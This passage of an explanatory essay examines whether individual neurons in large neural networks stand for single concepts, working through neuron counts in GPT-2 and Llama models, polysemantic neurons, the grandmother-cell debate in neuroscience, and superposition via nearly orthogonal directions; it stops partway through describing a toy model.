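# Can single neurons in very large networks be expected to stand for single concepts or words?

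## What would it mean for a neuron to stand for a word, and how many neurons does a large network have?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in those steps, adjusting them until the outputs are right. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do.

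A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs a single number. If a neuron gave a high number whenever a picture contained a dog and zero otherwise, anyone could check for dogs by reading that number. One reason to doubt that networks generally work this way is that the world holds far more distinct things than even a very large network has neurons. The strength of this argument depends on what it means for a neuron to stand for something and on how many neurons there are.

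### Neurons, parameters, concepts

Neurons come in layers, and each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces any negative result with zero (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, *Zoom In*, 2020). The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher has picked.

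In an invented example, a neuron has three inputs, from neurons that respond to snouts, fur and wheels. Its weights are 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0, and it adds a constant of −0.5. On a photograph of a dog, the inputs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so the sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the neuron fires. On a photograph of a car, the inputs are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so the sum is 0.1 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −2.2 and the activation is zero.

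The three weights and the constant are parameters, numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. So this toy example has four parameters and one neuron. A neuron in a real network has thousands of incoming connections, each with its own weight, so parameters outnumber neurons by thousands to one.

Convolutional image networks, such as InceptionV1, apply the same weights at every position in an image. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations called a channel, which researchers usually count as one neuron. By that count, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons.

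A concept here is anything a person can name or recognise, such as a dog, a bridge or the word "an". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Features are often concepts too, but not always. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that fire where fine detail on one side of a patch meets a smooth area on the other. This feature is useful for finding the edge of an object against a blurred background, but no ordinary word describes it.

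A neuron for the string of letters "dog" should fire on "hot dog" but not on "hound", while a neuron for the animal should do the reverse.

### Counting the neurons in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each list passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to width d. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, counting the activations before the compression as neurons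 but not the compressed output.

In the standard design the longer list has 4d entries, so each block has 4d neurons. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count. Attention uses four d × d grids of weights, or 4d² parameters. The MLP layer uses a d × 4d grid to expand and a 4d × d grid to compress, or 8d² parameters. A block therefore has about 12d² parameters, or 3d per neuron, so a transformer with P parameters has roughly P/(3d) neurons.

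For example, GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,542 million parameters, 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues. The formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1,475 million parameters, slightly less than the published total because it leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Dividing the formula's result by 3 × 1,600 gives 307,200 neurons, which matches 48 blocks of 6,400 neurons each. OpenAI reported the same figure in 2023, when it published an automated survey of every neuron in the model.

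Newer models have grown much faster in parameters than in neurons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's Llama models.

| Model | Blocks | Neurons per block | Neurons in all | Parameters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 | about 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | about 17,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | about 31,000 |
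| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | about 60,000 |

Llama 3.1 8B has about five times the parameters of GPT-2 XL and only half as many neurons again. Most of the reason is in the formula. A wider model has more neurons, but each of them also has more connections, so with the number of blocks held fixed the neuron count grows only as the square root of the parameter count. Four times the parameters buys twice the neurons. (For Llama the formula is rough. It predicts about 650,000 neurons for the 8B model, which is too many, partly because Llama's MLP layers use three grids of weights where the standard design has two.)

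Models with similar ability can also have quite different numbers of neurons. Kaplan and colleagues trained a shallow, wide transformer with 6 blocks and a width of 4,288, and its prediction error came within 3 percent of that of a model with GPT-2 XL's shape. By the same arithmetic, the shallow model has 102,912 neurons, a third as many. A model with a billion parameters has thousands of times fewer neurons that could each stand for a concept.

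A network has the same number of neurons however long the text is. GPT-2 XL runs all 307,200 of its neurons on every token, so a longer passage produces more activations from the same neurons.

### What "this neuron encodes dog" could mean

The claim that a neuron encodes a concept runs together at least four things:

- Sensitivity: when a dog is present, the neuron fires.
- Specificity: when the neuron fires, a dog is present.
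- Causal effect: changing the neuron's activation changes what the network outputs about dogs.
- Exclusivity: the neuron does this work alone, without other neurons.

A neuron can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on a million passages, of which 1,000 are about dogs. Neuron A fires on 950 of the dog passages and on 9,050 others. Its sensitivity is 95 percent, which sounds like a dog neuron, but only 950 of its 10,000 firings, or 9.5 percent, have anything to do with dogs. (Medical statistics defines specificity differently, as the share of dog-free passages on which the neuron stays silent. By that measure neuron A scores 99 percent. The measure flatters any detector of a rare thing, and nearly every concept is rare.)

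Neuron B fires on 100 passages, all of them about dogs. Its specificity is perfect and its sensitivity is 10 percent. If those are exactly the 100 passages about poodles, B is a perfect poodle neuron despite being a poor dog neuron, so its rating depends on which concept the researcher tests for.

Neurons C and D both fire on 900 of the dog passages and 50 others, which is good on both counts. The researcher then ablates each neuron, which means setting it to zero or to its average, on sentences where the next word should be "barked". The intact model gives that word a probability of 60 percent. Ablating C leaves the probability at 60 percent, so C tracks dogs but the later layers make no use of it here. Ablating D lowers the probability to 55 percent. It falls to 3 percent only when the researcher also ablates nine other neurons that fire on the same passages, so D has a causal effect on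 the prediction but is not the only neuron that does.

Researchers usually call a neuron concept-specific if it is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. This definition covers sensitivity and specificity but not the other two. The OpenAI survey warns that a neuron that fires on full stops might help the network capitalize the next word or count sentences, and that its firing pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

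Real neurons do worse than C and D. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, drawn from the 0.6 percent whose machine-written descriptions had scored best in the OpenAI survey. To test a description, they had to turn it into a list of strings, which meant deciding, for example, whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the test strings that fitted its description, and 50 percent of the strings that made it fire fitted the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Some of these mismatches may come from imprecise descriptions, which would make even a neuron that stands for a single concept appear not to.

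Huang and colleagues also transplanted activations to test for causal effect. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If that neuron represented the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way. The test is demanding because a neuron that represented the year jointly with nine others would probably fail too, so it tests for exclusivity as much as for causal effect.

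Exclusivity can be tested more directly. Arora and colleagues measure whether a chosen set of neurons is enough for a task by setting everything outside the set to its average activation and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. Applied to a single neuron, this comes very close to testing whether that neuron produces the behaviour alone.

All of this treats a neuron as either firing or not, but activations vary in strength. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their best-documented case is a direction rather than a single neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, treated as one unit, and this one responds to Arabic script.

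Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text and 81 percent of the tokens on which the direction was active. That share rose from 25 percent where the direction was barely active to 98 percent where it was strongly active, so how specific the direction looks depends on the activation threshold. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more because they change the output more, and that argument is sound for a one-layer model. The direction was less consistent in sensitivity, as it missed some instances of the common prefix "al-", where a different direction fired. Ablating the direction made Arabic text harder for the model to predict, which is the causal effect one would want if the direction stands for Arabic script.

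They then looked for a neuron that did the same job and found none. The neuron whose activity tracked the direction most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Someone inspecting the 512 neurons one at a time would have had little reason to think the model represented Arabic script.

### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of the mixed4e layer in InceptionV1.

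*Feature Visualization* (2017) first reported unit 55. Its method started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise one neuron's activation, while another term in the calculation pushed several such images to differ from one another. For most of the neurons shown, the images were variations on a theme, such as different kinds of ball, but for unit 55 they were cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the unit as responding to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

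The images that drive the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, or furry legs, or shiny bodywork, and not a blend of them. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that it picks up some subtle quality that cats and cars share, perhaps roundness. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. One of the 512 neurons in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

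A neuron that responds to varied inputs is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires on dogs' heads whether they face left or right. The pixels are arranged very differently in the two cases, but people easily see one concept. Whether inputs are "unrelated", as the definition requires, is a human judgement, and people can also mistake one concept for several. As OpenAI noted, a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word, and it could look like a jumble to them.

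One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping combinations of neurons. Whatever their cause, polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between concepts, which nobody can examine separately.

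## Does having more things to see than neurons rule out neurons for single concepts?

The case against a dog neuron rests on counting. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. A network with a billion parameters has only a few hundred thousand neurons.
2. Images contain far more than a few hundred thousand distinct things.
3. A neuron that stands for one concept cannot also stand for another.
4. Most of the things in images therefore have no neuron of their own.
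5. So a researcher should not expect to find a neuron for "dog", or for any other word.

GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, supports the first step of the argument, and an image network of the same design and size would have about as many neurons. Several authors have made versions of the argument. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, imagined a network of 1,000 neurons with one concept each. It could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and in practice fewer, because representing dogs well also requires subconcepts such as a dog's face. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) argues more formally that if the independent concepts outnumber the neurons, the network cannot give every concept an axis at right angles to all the others, as it would if each concept had its own neuron.

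In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and called this picture very convenient. Both versions of the argument count against it. But it is not obvious that there are more things to see than neurons, or that a general shortage of neurons affects whether a network has a neuron for a particular concept, such as dogs.

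### How many things are there to see?

Counts of things to see usually start with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under nouns. ImageNet's website lists 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, though the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives about 32,000 for the 2011 release. The nouns come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets. WordNet has 117,798 nouns in more than 82,000 sets, according to *Visual Concept Ontology for Image Annotations* (2014).

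Many of those nouns name things that can't be photographed. *Internet Explorer* (2023), which describes a system that learns from images it finds on the web, lists a random sample of 32 WordNet nouns, including "acidosis", "major power" and "chump change". About half of the 32 name something that could be photographed, and six are plants. If that small sample is representative, WordNet names perhaps 40,000 kinds of visible things, many of them plants that few people could name.

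People get by with fewer concepts than there are things to see. Biederman (1987), a psychologist, went through 30 pages of a Webster's dictionary and counted the nouns for objects that people can readily identify by sight. He included "penguin" but not "wood thrush", because most people could not tell a wood thrush from a sparrow. The sample implied about 1,600 such nouns in the whole dictionary. He roughly doubled that to 3,000 to be safe, allowed ten visibly different versions of each, and arrived at 30,000 objects. He thought even this was generous, since a person would have to learn 4.5 new objects every day until the age of 18. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimates that a person also knows about 5,000 individual faces on average.

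The largest inventories come from recent work on segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to an object. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a network from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks every instance in an image or video. They tested it on 207,000 different phrases and trained it on 4 million. A further training set, labelled by other AI models without human help, has 38 million phrases. To find rare concepts, they used a catalogue of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata, a public database.

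The table sets these inventories beside the neuron counts of some networks.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Basic kinds of object, on Biederman's generous estimate | 3,000 |
| Faces one person knows | 5,000 |
| **Neurons in InceptionV1** | **about 10,000** |
| ImageNet categories | 21,841 |
| Objects one person can tell apart, on Biederman's estimate | 30,000 |
| WordNet noun meanings, visible or not | over 82,000 |
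| Phrases in the SAM 3 test set | 207,000 |
| **Neurons in GPT-2 XL** | **307,200** |
| Phrases in the SAM 3 human-checked training set | 4 million |
| **Neurons in Llama 3.1 405B** | **6.7 million** |
| Entries in the SAM 3 catalogue | 22.4 million |
| Phrases in the SAM 3 machine-labelled training set | 38 million |

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, more than the number of entries in any inventory of single nouns. A network with a billion parameters therefore has more than enough neurons to give each named kind of object its own. Inventories exceed 307,200 entries only when they include phrases such as "striped cat" or the contents of a very large database. Pairing 10,000 nouns with 100 adjectives, for example, makes a million phrases but adds no new kinds of object.

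Nouns also multiply in subjects that interest people. ImageNet's best-known benchmark uses 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds, not counting wolves, foxes and wild dogs. An early version of ImageNet had 872 categories of bird and 197 of furniture, according to Deng (2009). Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog". Looking at dogs probably wouldn't settle this. Carion and colleagues had the same problem with their phrases. A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame, so they had three experts mark up the test images and accepted more than one reading as correct.

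But the division is only partly a matter of taste. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues found in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that people's classifications of everyday objects have one basic level, at which the categories carry the most information and differ most from one another. Biederman's 3,000 kinds are at that level, and even InceptionV1 has three times as many neurons.

Lists of words also leave out features that have no name. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to the border between sharp and blurred areas. Researchers have done little to identify such features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Nameless features also use up neurons, so a network might run short even if it had more neurons than there are nouns.

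On the other hand, a network needs no neurons for many of the things in the world. If it never learned to tell one species of dock plant from another, it does not need a neuron for each. The relevant number is how many concepts a given network represents. That number could well be in the millions, but nobody can find it by counting the things in the world or the words in a dictionary.

### What a shortage of neurons proves

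Suppose a network has N neurons and represents M concepts, where M is greater than N. If each neuron stands for at most one concept, at least M − N concepts have no neuron of their own, but up to N concepts may still have one. The counts alone don't limit the share of neurons that stand for a single concept, which could be anywhere from none to all.

The shortage of neurons is a problem only for researchers who choose a concept first and then look for its neuron. If they draw the concept at random from the M, their chance of success is at most N/M. Researchers can also start with a neuron and look for what makes it fire, as OpenAI did for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The shortage gives them no reason to expect failure, because every neuron could stand for a single word even if most words had no neuron.

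With M = 10 million concepts and N = 300,000 neurons, at least 9.7 million concepts have no neuron of their own, so a search for the neuron of a randomly chosen concept succeeds at most 3 percent of the time. If each concept that had any neurons had ten, as a safeguard or by accident, only 30,000 concepts could have them, and the success rate would be at most 0.3 percent.

But "dog" is not a random draw from 10 million concepts. Some concepts come up constantly and most hardly ever. Word counts in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second commonest word appears half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and the kth 1/k times as often. If the use of concepts follows the same law, the share of all use that falls to the N commonest is

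(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is about 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of n. That gives 13.19 for N = 300,000 and 16.70 for M = 10 million. The first is 79 percent of the second, so neurons for the most common 3 percent of concepts would cover about 79 percent of the occasions on which the network needs a concept.

| Commonest concepts with a neuron each | Share of the 10 million concepts | Share of all use under Zipf's law |
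|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 300,000 | 3% | 79% |

The 79 percent figure depends heavily on how steeply use falls off from common concepts to rare ones. If the kth most common concept came up 1/√k times as often as the first, the top 300,000 would account for only 17 percent of use. Zipf's law describes words, and extending it to things in pictures is an assumption. Still, "dog" is near the top on any plausible curve. If the most common concepts got neurons first, "dog" would have one even though 97 percent of concepts did not. The fifth step of the argument would then be false even though the fourth was true.

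Counting concepts and neurons cannot show whether training gives the most common concepts their own neurons first. At least one case suggests that a common concept can lack one. Fortune (2021) reported on OpenAI's study of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP could recognise photographs of San Francisco, and often the neighbourhood, so the researchers expected to find a neuron for the city. They found none, and none for "city" or "California" either. OpenAI explained that the information sits in the activations in "a more exotic way". A shortage of neurons may be part of the reason, but if it were the only one, a visual concept as ordinary as "city" should have been among the last to lack its own neuron.

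### Concepts that share neurons, and concepts made of parts

The argument also assumes that each concept needs its own neuron. Each concept could instead have a different set of neurons, and a neuron could belong to many sets. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows that if each set has at most k neurons, and k is small compared with the total number of neurons, then M concepts need at least about (k! × M)^(1/k) neurons, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For 10 million concepts, the minimum is 10 million neurons with one neuron per concept, about 4,470 with sets of up to two, and about 390 with sets of up to three.

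These are minimums. Even if a network has a different set of neurons for each concept, the active neurons might not be enough to identify which concepts are present, especially when several appear together and their sets overlap. But a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as the concepts share neurons.

A unit can also detect different concepts at different times. SAM 3 has a component that computes the probability that the requested concept appears anywhere in the image. Its output detects striped cats when the user types "striped cat" and yellow school buses when the user types "yellow school bus", so the network doesn't need 4 million such outputs to handle 4 million phrases.

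Many concepts are also made up of other concepts. An extreme case is Biederman's own theory of human vision, in which people recognise objects from 36 simple volumes, such as cylinders, bricks and wedges, and how they join. A cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is across the top. Biederman multiplied the options for relative size, position and type of join to get 57.6 ways of joining two volumes. The fraction comes from an estimate that only 80 percent of objects have a definite top and bottom. Two volumes give 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 75,000 possible objects. Adding a third multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, giving 154 million.

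In support, Biederman reported that people who saw simple line drawings for a tenth of a second could name the objects from only two or three of their parts. This is evidence about people, and it does not establish that the 36 volumes are the right ones. But the arithmetic shows how a few dozen units for parts, plus some more for their arrangement, could cover all 30,000 objects a person knows without any unit standing for a single kind of object, such as cups.

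Smith gives a smaller example, a network that deals with red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares. It could use nine neurons, one for each coloured shape, or six, three for colours and three for shapes. The six-neuron network has fewer neurons than coloured shapes and no neuron for "red triangle", but each neuron is still monosemantic. For example, one fires for red things and another for triangles.

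So a shortage of neurons does not by itself make neurons polysemantic. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* argues from this shortage that neurons often encode several concepts, but the argument depends on the word "independent" in its premise. "Red triangle" is not independent of "red" and "triangle". The largest inventories of concepts are full of such combinations, so the argument is weakest for the counts that seem to support it most. Alexander's point about subconcepts is weaker for the same reason. A dog's fur and snout do take up neurons, but the same neurons can also help represent cats, foxes and bears.

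### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists have had the same argument for more than fifty years about the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that fires when people see or hear their grandmother and at no other time. The name goes back to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, in which a concept has thousands of neurons rather than one. Discover's *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?* retells it. A neurosurgeon discovers 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother, and removes them from the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* to cure his obsession with his mother. The surgeon then looks for the neurons that respond to grandmothers.

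In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow made a serious proposal related to this idea, a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He held that what a person perceives at any moment depends on a fairly small number of active cells among a great many silent ones, and that each active cell stands for something about as complex as what a word can name. A scene would take several cells, much as describing it takes several words. This partly accommodates the objection that there are more things to see than neurons, because each cell stands for a piece that can recur in many scenes rather than for a whole scene.

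The objection was standard by then and still has defenders. In *Grandmother Cells*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2014) wrote that the brain has many neurons, "but not enough for each object and name that you know". The arithmetic makes this doubtful. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons. If every concept took 10,000 of them, there would be room for 10 million concepts, hundreds of times more than Biederman's estimate of the objects people know. That leaves a wide margin, even though most neurons have other functions.

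In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings that seemed to show grandmother cells. The patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. One neuron responded strongly to several pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not to other celebrities. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for her written name, and for pictures of her masked as Catwoman. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, responsive neurons in this region fired for only 1 to 3 percent of the pictures on average. Researchers could work out from their firing which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph of that person.

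Some of the neurons were less selective than the headlines suggested. Asim Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which defends grandmother cells, notes that one neuron fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* points out that if the brain had only one Aniston neuron among billions, an electrode would almost never hit it, so finding one implies that there are many. The patients also saw a few hundred pictures at most, so, as Sejnowski says, it is still unclear how selective the Aniston neuron was.

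In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quiroga, estimated from the recordings that such a cell responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person can recognise. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a range they took from Biederman's work, that is 50 to 150 objects per cell.

Researchers can easily mistake a cell like that for a grandmother cell. Suppose it responds to 0.5 percent of objects, and they test it with 100 unrelated pictures. It will respond to none of them about 61 percent of the time, to exactly one about 30 percent of the time, and to two or more about 9 percent of the time. About three in four of the cells that respond at all will therefore respond to only one picture and look like cells for one concept.

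Waydo's estimate assumed that all the cells were equally selective. The physicists Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, refitted the data without that assumption. They found that fewer than 5 percent of the detected cells responded to many things, while the rest responded very rarely. They also allowed for cells that stay silent throughout an experiment and so go undetected, which may outnumber the detected cells 30 to 1. With these included, the selective cells could cover 100,000 categories or more, enough for one concept per group of cells. The same recordings therefore fit both a code in which each cell responds to a hundred things and one in which it responds to only one. Showing each patient more pictures would help to distinguish these codes, though no experiment can show a patient everything.

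Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, made the best-known case for single-concept cells in 2009. On his "localist" view, a neuron codes for one familiar thing, does not directly help to represent anything else, and has an output that can be interpreted without looking at other neurons. Bowers took the highly selective neurons in the recordings as support. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that he took too narrow a view of the alternative, distributed representation, in which a pattern over many neurons represents a concept. Distributed representations can take many forms, and some include very selective neurons. A selective neuron is therefore weak evidence for either side. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a 2019 history of the debate, argues that showing that grandmother cells are possible is not enough reason to accept them.

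Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, accept that very familiar things may have their own neurons but argue that these neurons hardly matter for recognition. They cite an experiment on monkeys that found neurons specific to one category of picture. When the experimenters left those neurons out of the analysis, the remaining ones still distinguished the categories just as well. This shows that the information was available elsewhere, but the monkeys may still have used the specific neurons, since the experimenters removed them from the data and not from the brain. Thomas and French's second observation avoids this problem. They found no report of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise one familiar object and nothing else.

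Studies from 2025 have not settled the dispute, partly because the answer seems to depend on whether a study tests broad categories or individual items. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that each of five broad picture categories involved many neurons at once. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* looked at memory for individual items and found signs of a code that uses few neurons, but only for items that had raised a neuron's firing at first viewing and that the person later remembered.

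Collins and Jin accept that the counting argument is correct for the cells that represent what is being seen. N such cells with one meaning each can distinguish only N mutually exclusive possibilities, while combinations of firing and silent cells can distinguish up to 2^N. By their figures, 300 neurons could distinguish about 10^30 faces. But recognising something also means recalling what one knows about it, and the brain stores that knowledge in the connections between neurons.

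Suppose a person remembers 5,000 people, with 10,000 bits of information about each. At about one bit per connection, this takes 50 million connections. A neuron has about 10,000 connections, so the person needs 5,000 neurons to store the information. That is enough to have one neuron for each remembered person without adding any more.

They support this with two older models of memory, each with 1,000 input neurons. John Hopfield's model has nearly one million connections and stores each memory in the connections between the 50 neurons active in it. Because different memories share some connections, they interfere with each other, and recall noticeably deteriorates at about 250 memories. A model by Eric Baum, John Moody and Frank Wilczek gives each memory its own neuron. It holds 500 memories with the same number of connections and 50 percent more neurons.

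Whether sharing neurons between memories reduces the number needed depends on how much information each memory carries. Collins and Jin concede that it does when a memory carries much less than 10,000 bits. The threshold is the amount of information that one neuron's connections can hold. Artificial networks also store information in their connections, so similar reasoning should apply to them, at least roughly. If a parameter holds about one bit, the threshold is some 5,000 bits per concept in GPT-2 XL and 60,000 in Llama 3.1 405B. A network learns a great deal about dogs, so a neuron for dogs might not increase the number of neurons it needs. A neuron for an obscure deer species would waste connections, because the network learns only a few facts about that species.

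## How can a network represent more concepts than it has neurons?

Sharing neurons between concepts is useful only if later layers can detect which concepts are present, and this is harder when several are present at once.

### Patterns instead of single neurons

The simplest scheme gives each concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and note that it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains.

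Distributed codes, which spread each concept over several neurons, are attractive because they offer so many patterns. A group of n on-off neurons has 2^n patterns, so 20 neurons have more than a million. Elhage and colleagues compare three codes for 16 items, made from four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons. A second code needs eight, because it has separate neurons for shapes and colours, as in Smith's example. A third uses four neurons and gives each item one of their 2^4 = 16 patterns. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes composition, the idea behind the eight-neuron code, from superposition, the idea behind the four-neuron code, whose neurons have no simple meaning.

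Unlike the local code, both of the smaller codes can be ambiguous when two items appear together. In the eight-neuron code, a red triangle and a blue square turn on the same four neurons as a red square and a blue triangle. In the four-neuron code, if a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, together they produce 0111, which is the pattern for a third item.

More generally, M items can form 2^M different sets. If any set might appear, the network needs a distinct pattern for each, and n on-off neurons have only 2^n patterns. So n must be at least M, even if items share neurons.

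Sharing helps because most concepts are absent most of the time, a condition known as sparsity. A photograph of a street may contain cars, windows and a dog, but it probably doesn't contain a glacier or a violin. If exactly 20 of a million concepts are present, there are about 2^337.5 possible sets, so 338 on-off neurons have enough patterns to give each set its own. But a layer of a network computes weighted sums of activations and can't look up patterns in a table, so a useful code has to be readable through weighted sums.

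### Nearly orthogonal directions

One such code gives each concept a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer. A concept present with strength x adds x times its direction to the layer's activations. To read the concept back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the results. If the direction has length 1 and no other concept is present, the sum is x. A concept with its own neuron is a special case, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others.

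When a second concept is present, it adds an unwanted amount to the reading, called interference. If both concepts have strength 1, the interference equals the dot product of their directions, which is the sum of the products of their matching weights. It is zero if the directions are orthogonal (at right angles), but a layer of n neurons has room for only n directions that are all orthogonal to one another.

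The number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles is far larger and grows exponentially with n. Even random directions are usually nearly at right angles when n is large, because their dot product is a sum of n small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. The dot product averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

If a layer of 1,600 neurons represents a million concepts as random directions, the interference between any two concepts has a standard deviation of 1/√1,600 = 0.025. When 20 concepts are present, each with strength 1, the reading for an absent concept is the sum of 20 such contributions. These partly cancel, so the sum's standard deviation is √20 × 0.025, or about 0.11, rather than 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. The reading for a concept that is present is 1 plus about the same amount of noise.

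If the next layer counts every reading above 0.5 as a detection, noise must reach about 4.5 standard deviations to cause a false detection of an absent concept. The chance of that is about 4 in a million for each absent concept, and there are almost a million of them, so an input produces about four false detections on average. The table shows how that average changes with the number of concepts present.

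| Concepts present | Standard deviation of the noise | False detections per input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 780 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 12,700 |

The layer can represent a huge number of possible concepts, but only a few at a time. With 10 concepts present, it makes one false detection in about 8,000 inputs, but with 40, false detections outnumber real ones by about 20 to 1.

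With 20 concepts present, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts false detections from four per input to one per 25 inputs. At 0.6, only about one input in 400 contains a concept that the layer misses. These rates depend on every concept having strength 1. A concept present at strength 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise at any threshold.

Choosing the directions more cleverly would not reduce the average interference by much. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a minimum of (F − d)/(d(F − 1)) for the average squared interference in any readout by weighted sums, where F is the number of features and d the number of neurons. For a million features and 1,600 neurons, the square root of this minimum is 0.02498, almost exactly what random directions give.

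Directions from trained networks interfere slightly more. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find such directions. Even with the best possible readout, average squared interference was 0.6 to 20 percent above the minimum. When they trained autoencoders in the same way on a network with random weights, the excess nearly disappeared, so most of it seems to come from what the trained networks had learned.

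### A toy model of superposition

Random directions show only that superposition is possible. To test whether training produces it, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data for which they knew every feature in advance.

Each input is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

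h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

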